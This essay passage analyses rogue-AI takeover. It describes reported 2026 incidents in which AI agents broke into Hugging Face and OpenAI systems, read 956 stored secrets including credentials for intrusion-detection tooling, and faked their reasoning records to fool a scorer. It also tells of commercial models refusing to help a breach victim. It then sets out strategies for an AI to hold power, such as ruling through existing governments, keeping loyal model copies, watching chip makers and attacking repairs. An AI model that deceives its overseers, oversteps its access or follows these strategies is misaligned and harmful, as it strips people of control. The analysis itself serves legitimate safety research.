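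Fast growth is also easier to see. The Slammer worm clogged networks around the world within minutes, and in early July OpenAI's agents were so active that they crashed the service they were using to exchange messages. A rogue AI might have to choose between growing fast openly and growing slowly in secret. The defenders' delays are dangerous mainly if it can grow fast in secret, which a very capable AI might manage for a while on machines whose owners expect them to be busy.

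### What the optimists can point to

Optimists can fairly call the 2026 incidents small. Schneier notes that the only customer content the agents reached at Hugging Face was five datasets, apparently connected with the test. According to Axios, they also ran their own code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Forlini reports that most of their roughly 17,600 recorded actions failed.

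It is less clear whether defenders stopped the agents. Hugging Face did remove the intruder. But Wijk and colleagues found that the agents' activity dropped off after many of their runs ended on 12 July, and the researchers don't know why so many ended at once. Agents kept moving through OpenAI's network until 19 July. Axios reports that they read 956 stored secrets there, including credentials for OpenAI's intrusion detection tool. An AI could use those credentials to help it stay hidden.

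The defenders' own AI did better. Hugging Face used it to raise the alarm and then to sort through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days. But the commercial models it first tried refused to help, because their safety rules didn't distinguish a victim studying an attack from an attacker. Hugging Face had to switch to a freely downloadable Chinese model. OpenAI then gave Hugging Face access to its models without those restrictions, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Such access is easier to arrange before an attack than during one.

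OpenAI had AI monitors too, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that its current system for reading agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The company made this estimate with hindsight, and it assumes that the record of the agents' reasoning is accurate. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had faked part of the record in about 7 per cent of the cases they examined, by appearing to run one command while running another. The agents did this to deceive the scorer, and only on a small scale.

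Companies also slowed down afterwards, as the economists would predict. OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible and paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models meant for release. It was still holding back its largest planned run when it published its account on 26 August. It now expects staff to pause any activity behind a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If this rule works, it removes most of the delay used in the table, at least for agents on OpenAI's own machines. But OpenAI introduced the rule after a public embarrassment, and it had let three earlier warnings go by.

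This is mixed evidence for Barnett's view that gradual change gives warning. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents defied their users, broke out of tests or faked results. The largest incident became public and led to a correction, but people mostly did not act on the warnings that got less attention.

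Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, draws a much darker conclusion. She argues that the agents made little effort to hide from human investigators but could easily have done so if they had wanted to. She expects agents to be able to set up a lasting, hidden operation inside an AI company within about six months. Her personal view is that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to a takeover that began inside such a company (Cotra, in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*). Her point about concealment is strong, but her estimate of how far along we are is much weaker, because it measures progress in bad behaviour and largely leaves out the resources the agents would need.

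One of Barnett's readers gave a reason why defenders might get less warning than the pace of change suggests. AIs with an advantage over people might expect better safeguards to remove it soon, and so strike before then.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend an approach that doesn't rely on warnings. They want to make society more resilient, meaning better at absorbing and recovering from any kind of harm. They favour many overlapping defences, better security for important systems, compulsory incident reporting and whistleblower protection. They think these measures would work against a rogue AI much as they work against criminals who use AI, so nobody has to settle in advance which danger is greater.

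The Medicare case gives little support to relying on quick detection. Twelve weeks passed with little harm because the portal was separate from patients' records. The minister responsible has since asked for the portal's data to be moved to a better-protected government site. OpenAI says it would welcome compulsory reporting, which would have shortened the 29 days when it knew about the incident and Australia did not.

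Resilience takes time to build, however. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect AI to change society over decades because organisations are slow to change how they work. Defenders are organisations too, which suggests that building resilience could also take decades. In September 2026, for example, the agency that runs Australia's health insurance was still checking its security inbox once a day.

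## Keeping control after seizing it

A rogue AI might seize power because defenders responded too slowly, but they would keep responding afterwards, and most of the advantages that let a small attacker win would weaken. Surprise works only once, neutral governments can change their minds, and engineers can repair what the AI has broken. To stay in power, the AI would have to use its temporary advantages to gain a much larger share of the world's resources before everyone else recovered.

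### How the advantages run out

Suppose that a rogue AI has 0.5 per cent of the world's resources and is ten times as effective as its opponents. Only a tenth of the rest of the world's resources are in the fight, and half of those are out of action. The strength ratio is (10 × 0.005) / (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.995), which is almost exactly 1, so the AI is an even match for everyone fighting it. The table shows what happens as the defenders recover while the AI's share stays at 0.5 per cent.

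| Stage | e | a | d | Strength ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI seizes power | 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Engineers repair everything | 10 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Half of the rest of the world's resources are in the fight | 10 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 |
| All of them are in the fight | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Defenders learn enough to halve the AI's effectiveness | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.025 |

The AI owns as much at the end as at the beginning, but its strength falls to a twentieth of its opponents' because they repair their machines and join the fight. This happens before they have learned anything about its methods.

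Repairs would probably come first, though a hostile AI would interfere with them. Neutral countries would take longer to join the defense, but a government that had just watched an AI seize power in a neighboring country would have a clearer reason to act than one that had only seen a few suspicious programs. The AI's advantage in effectiveness would probably last longest, because defenders have to understand a method before they can copy or block it.

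This AI needs about 9 per cent of the world's resources to match everyone else at full strength, so its size relative to the rest of the world has to grow twentyfold. That takes 4.3 doublings, or about 17 months if each doubling takes four months. Few governments would stay neutral that long after an open seizure of power.

Taxing people would be quicker. A 10 per cent tax on world output would put the AI slightly ahead of everyone else combined. But if everyone opposed the AI, few would pay. The East India Company avoided this problem in Bengal by taking over a tax system that already worked and leaving Indian officials to run it. A rogue AI's best chance of growing after a seizure might likewise be to rule through existing governments, so that most people kept paying taxes to what looked like the same state.

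### Whether winning ends the competition

Pessimists can answer that the winner would not let its rivals recover. If it closes the other laboratories and monitors their chips, the recovery shown in the later rows of the table never happens.

The economist Bryan Caplan made a similar argument about human dictators in *The totalitarian threat* (2008), a chapter in a book on global catastrophes. In his 2005 summary on Econlib's blog, he says that a totalitarian regime survives only if it solves the problem of succession, which means that each new generation of leaders has to believe in it. While freer countries exist, the regime must either let its future leaders learn from them, which demoralises those leaders, or fall dangerously behind. A world government would avoid this dilemma because there would be no other countries to fall behind. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog by law professors,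 also concludes that a global regime would have no rival that could overthrow it or show its subjects a freer way to live.

This argument weakens the economists' claim, because most of their evidence comes from situations with outsiders. Hanson's firms have competitors, and the states that balanced against a would-be conqueror were still independent. If a rogue AI ruled everywhere, there would be no outsiders. Succession might also be easier for an AI than for a dictator, since an AI doesn't die.

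Estimates of how likely this is are guesswork. Caplan wrote in another post that a world totalitarian order was "probably more likely than most people think" (Econlib (2008)). The Volokh Conspiracy post puts the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two at far less than 50 per cent, even if a world government already existed. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, stresses that such a regime would first have to dominate a large part of the world, then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance, and political and social change.

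Caplan's argument also assumes the hardest part is over, since it concerns a government that already rules the whole world. A rogue AI that had captured one large country would still face the rest, which would have working laboratories and strong reason to use them. The AI would get the benefit of having no rivals only once it controlled every state able to build a competing AI.

### Whether a regime could stay the same

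In *AGI and lock-in* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make extremely stable regimes possible. They think it would become feasible to perfectly preserve a detailed description of almost any set of values, and to build institutions that would very probably pursue those values competently for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes one way to keep control. Human regimes can't be sure that their supporters will stay loyal, but a regime staffed by AI could save a copy of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its workers with fresh copies, so any change in a worker's views would last only until the next replacement. MacAskill and Moorhouse also think that advanced AI could let a ruler make threats that it couldn't take back, such as a promise to retaliate even when retaliation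 would hurt the ruler too. A rogue AI with few resources would need far less to make a believable threat than to build an army.

The method needs a perfectly loyal model to copy, so a rogue AI would have to find out whether its own copies were loyal. It might find this easier than people do, but its makers had failed to solve the same problem. A frozen guard also doesn't learn, so opponents could study it for years, and each weakness they found would be in all of its copies. If the AI kept improving its guards instead, each new version would be a successor that might have different goals, and Caplan's succession problem would return.

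Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that anyone's values could stay fixed for so long. Erdil told Patel that a permanent set of values would be unlike anything in history. He thinks people who expect one imagine a single AI with a stable goal, and overlook disagreements among many AIs and how values drift when they stop working well in a new environment. Besiroglu added that digital storage doesn't guarantee preservation, since internet links soon stop working. But web pages disappear mostly because nobody pays to keep them, and a regime whose survival depended on a file would keep many copies and check them against each other.

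Erdil's argument about drift is stronger. He thinks a society's values depend mainly on its technology and economy, because some values help the people who hold them compete. Patel replied that technology might one day stop changing because all the practical inventions had been made, and that values might then stop changing too. Besiroglu accepted that change would slow and that some things might become more fixed, but he doubted that anyone today could usefully plan for that.

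Erdil's mechanism works through competition, so it would have only a weak effect on a rogue AI with no rivals. Drift in the AI's values over a thousand years might not help people either, because they would then be living under an AI with different values, unless the drift split its copies into factions that fought each other. Lasting control also doesn't require trillions of years. An AI that stayed in charge for thirty years, through repairs, rearmament and several serious attempts to remove it, would have done what the economists think a small AI can't do.

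### Conquest and trade

Holding power might be such a burden that an AI would prefer not to seize it. Barnett argues that we should compare taking over the world with getting very rich within the existing system of trade and law. War is risky and wasteful. He adds that if people are so weak that an AI could easily beat them, they pose little threat to it and it gains little by beating them.

Erdil illustrated the point to Patel with North Sentinel Island, whose few inhabitants refuse contact with outsiders. He said that the United States could probably invade it and nobody could stop it, but the island isn't worth the trouble. He expects AIs to grow up inside an economy whose norms and rules help everyone coordinate, and thinks they would be worse off for breaking those rules. An AI that already received almost all of the world's income would gain little by taking the rest. Patel's counterexample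 was the East India Company, which could also have kept trading but conquered territory instead.

The two examples differ in what the weaker side owned. Bengal had taxes worth collecting, while North Sentinel Island has almost nothing that an American government wants. At first people would be in Bengal's position, because they own nearly all the land, power stations and chips. The AI would therefore have the most to gain from conquest when it was weakest, and less as it grew richer. This supports Erdil if the AI expects to keep what it earns. One of Barnett's readers doubted that it would. If AIs without political rights came to own more than 95 per cent of the world's capital within a few years, governments might well tax or confiscate it, and the AIs would then want some force of their own to stop them.

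Another reader objected that people remain an indirect threat as long as they can build new AIs with other goals, which nobody on North Sentinel Island can do. The reader added that an AI might gain far more from a war than it lost. If it could go on to collect most of the sun's energy, a war that set it back fifty years might hardly matter to it. Barnett's comparison fits an AI that expects a future much like the present better than one that expects to expand into space.

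The threat from new AIs gives a rogue AI a reason to rule even if it wants nothing that people own. To counter that threat, it would need to control chips and who trains new models, but it might leave almost everything else alone.

### A superintelligence that wants zinc

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Thompson (2026) asks how an AI would treat people once it was too strong for them to punish. He imagines a superintelligence, an AI far more able than any human, that wants to make paperclips and cares nothing for human welfare. It needs zinc, which people own, and can either buy or steal it. Thompson then makes humanity's position in this scenario steadily worse.

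At the start, governments can still punish theft. The AI does best if it steals and goes unpunished, less well if it trades, and worst if it steals and is punished. A government will punish a theft only if letting it pass would harm people more than punishing it would. The AI can foresee this, so it trades if it would be punished and steals otherwise.

Thompson next makes the AI too strong to punish but gives it rivals of equal strength. People can move some of their zinc production to a rival's territory, so the AI may prefer to "skim", taking little enough that they stay. The AI skims if

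δ × (S − s) ≥ S − T

where S is what it gets by stealing everything now, T is what it gets each year by skimming, and s is what it gets each year after people have left. The discount factor δ measures patience: it is the value to the AI today of one unit of zinc next year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that S is 100, T is 40 and s is 10. The AI then skims if δ is at least 60/90, or two thirds.

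In the next version nobody can leave, because one AI dominates or the AIs collude. The condition stays the same, but s is now low because people who have lost everything make less zinc. A patient AI therefore taxes people but leaves them enough to keep working. Thompson takes this from a later work by Olson, who argued that a secure ruler has an "encompassing interest" in the prosperity of the people he taxes.

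In the bleakest version, the AI has only one chance to take anything, so it has no future revenue to protect. But it can't steal zinc that hasn't been produced yet. If people make only enough for their own use, robbing them isn't worth the effort, and an AI that wants more has to pay them in advance. It will do so if it is patient enough to wait for delivery. If trade is worth 50 to the AI and ignoring people is worth 40, its discount factor over the waiting time must be at least 0.8. Thompson borrowed the idea from Peter Leeson's work on bandits in precolonial west central Africa. The great strength of the threat to produce no surplus is that it needs no organisation, since nobody has a reason to produce a surplus that a thief will take.

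Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires an impatient AI that people can neither punish nor escape. He expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it has no natural lifespan. He also warns that training AIs to care only about the short term, which some researchers propose as a safety measure, could make a powerful one more destructive.

The model depends heavily on s being low. If machines could mine the zinc as well as people do, the AI would lose nothing by robbing people. Thompson replies, citing comparative advantage, that even if the AI were better at everything, its computing power would have more valuable uses than mining, so it would gain by leaving that work to people. Comparative advantage guarantees that some trade would benefit both sides, but not that people could live on what they earned, and they need land and energy that the AI might use for something else.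 Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for example by polluting. He suggests that they could pay it to stop, but it isn't clear what they would pay with if it wanted nothing they had.

A ruler's patience also depends on whether it expects to stay in power. Suppose the AI in the example values next year's zinc as much as this year's, but has only a 60 per cent chance of still being in charge in a year. Its discount factor is then effectively 0.6, which is below two thirds, so it takes everything now. A rogue AI would be in this position just after a seizure, because its advantages would be fading and its opponents recovering. Thompson's reassurance applies to an AI whose control is already secure, and the months before then might be much worse.

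In the version of the model with no escape, the AI is a dictator, and Thompson notes that the same logic covers an AI that enslaves people and keeps them healthy because they work better. That would be lasting control by any definition. Moderate taxes would help the AI keep control, since people with something left to lose are less likely to rebel.

### Why the two sides might fight anyway

If war wastes resources, both sides should prefer a deal. *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, by the philosopher Simon Goldstein, uses a standard theory of war to explain why AI and humanity might not reach one. In this theory, two sides dispute a pot of resources. Each can fight for the whole pot or accept a share, and fighting destroys part of it. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning and a war would destroy a fifth of the pot. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 of the pot to each side,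 so both would do better with any split that gives each of them more than 0.4.

The width of the range of acceptable deals equals the fraction that war would destroy, which here is a fifth. This makes the reply about the size of the prize more precise. If the prize is everything an AI could ever gain in space, and a war on Earth would destroy a millionth of it, both sides would still prefer some deal to war, but the range is so narrow that even a tiny disagreement about who would win would rule out a deal.

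Goldstein expects people and AIs to disagree widely about who would win a war. Suppose an AI puts its chance of winning at 80 per cent and people put the AI's chance at 30 per cent. The AI will want at least 0.64 of what they are dividing and people will want at least 0.56, which adds up to more than the whole. Estimates could differ this much because test scores are a poor guide to who would win a war, nobody has fought such a war before, and even an AI's makers don't fully understand how it reaches its decisions. An AI could try to settle the disagreement by demonstrating its abilities, but if its strength lies in a secret way into other people's computers, the demonstration would let them close it.

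The other difficulty is that nobody could hold the AI to its promises. Suppose that the AI has a 30 per cent chance of winning a war this year, that everyone knows it will have an 80 per cent chance from next year on, and that a war would still destroy a fifth of the pot. If people fight now, they can expect 0.56 of the pot every year. If they wait, the AI can insist on 0.64 from next year, which leaves them at most 0.36. Over ten years, fighting now is worth 5.6 times a year's pot to them, while peace is worth at most 4.24 times, even if the AI hands over the entire first year's pot to keep it. Over only three years, peace could be worth slightly more than war. People therefore have a stronger reason to fight before the balance shifts when control will last longer. The AI could settle the matter by promising not to use its later strength, but only if the promise were enforceable. Goldstein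 notes that a compromise over an off-switch has the same flaw, because whoever gives way becomes weaker in every later dispute.

After a seizure of power, the AI becomes the side that loses by waiting. In the opening example, its strength ratio falls from 1 to 0.05 as the others recover, so its chance of winning under the simplest contest formula falls from a half to about 5 per cent. People might offer to leave the AI alone if it let them repair their power grids, but once the grids were working nothing would make them keep their word. The AI would do better to keep attacking the repairs, and people who understood this would have less reason to stay neutral. A seizure that relied on temporary advantages would therefore probably lead to more fighting, which would use up a large share of the resources of an AI that held only 0.5 per cent of the world's total.

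The fighting might also be hard to limit, with no obvious place for either side to stop. Human enemies often spare each other's cities because each has cities to lose. Goldstein points out that an AI may have no cities or civilians, and its data centres may be inside human cities.

Goldstein applies the theory only to AIs with roughly human-level power, because a far more powerful AI would have no more reason to bargain with people than people have to bargain with ants. One commenter on *Will AI and humanity go to war?* doubted that AI would stay in that range for long, and another thought a dangerous AI might be more like an earthquake than a rival, with nobody to negotiate with. Both doubts make a deal less likely, but they do little to improve a small rogue AI's chances of keeping control, because it would be too weak to treat people like ants while it was consolidating its power.

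### Stopping others from organising

Rulers are often weaker than the people they rule. Goldstein cites the economist Thomas Schelling's example of one man with six bullets who holds off a mob of twenty. The mob would win if it rushed him together, but it fails if its members can't coordinate. A rogue AI could rule in the same way by keeping participation in any resistance low, without owning more than a small share of the world.

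By the strength ratio, an AI with 0.5 per cent of the world's resources and a tenfold advantage in effectiveness stays ahead only while its opponents use less than about 5 per cent of their resources against it, assuming none of those resources are out of action. Peacetime military budgets already use about half that much, so the AI would lose its lead if governments doubled them. It would have to prevent ordinary rearmament as well as revolution, which would mean controlling the few large states that account for most military spending.

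Surveillance on that scale takes a lot of labour. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989 for a population of some 16 million, or about one for every 180 people. At the same rate, watching eight billion people would take about 45 million agents. If each AI chip ran ten copies, an illustrative rate, running that many agents would take more than a fifth of the world's AI chips. A rogue AI with 0.5 per cent of the chips could run about a million copies, so each would have to watch 8,000 people. A copy might be able to read that many people's messages, but making arrests would be harder because it would need robots or human police.

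The Stasi also failed to keep East Germany's government in power. The government fell within weeks in the autumn of 1989, after its citizens had seen others escape through Hungary and the Soviet Union had declined to send in troops. The regime controlled neither the open border nor the Soviet decision, as Caplan's argument would predict. The case is weaker evidence about a ruler that has no border and doesn't need a patron.

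An AI could keep control with much less effort by watching only the people able to threaten it. If it controlled the few companies that make advanced chips or own most of the computing power, it could prevent rivals from training new models while ignoring nearly everyone else. This is the most plausible way for a rogue AI to keep control without being stronger than the rest of the world combined. It would still need to infiltrate the United States, China and Taiwan at about the same time and stay there while their governments looked for it, because any one of them that escaped its control could start rebuilding.

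The economists' requirement is therefore too strong as stated. A rogue AI that had already taken over would only have to stay stronger than any coalition that could form before the AI noticed and broke it up, not stronger than everyone else combined. That coalition might be very small if the AI could monitor every large state. But if even one major power escaped its monitoring, the coalition could grow to include most of the world's resources, and the AI would again need close to the share that the economists say it needs.
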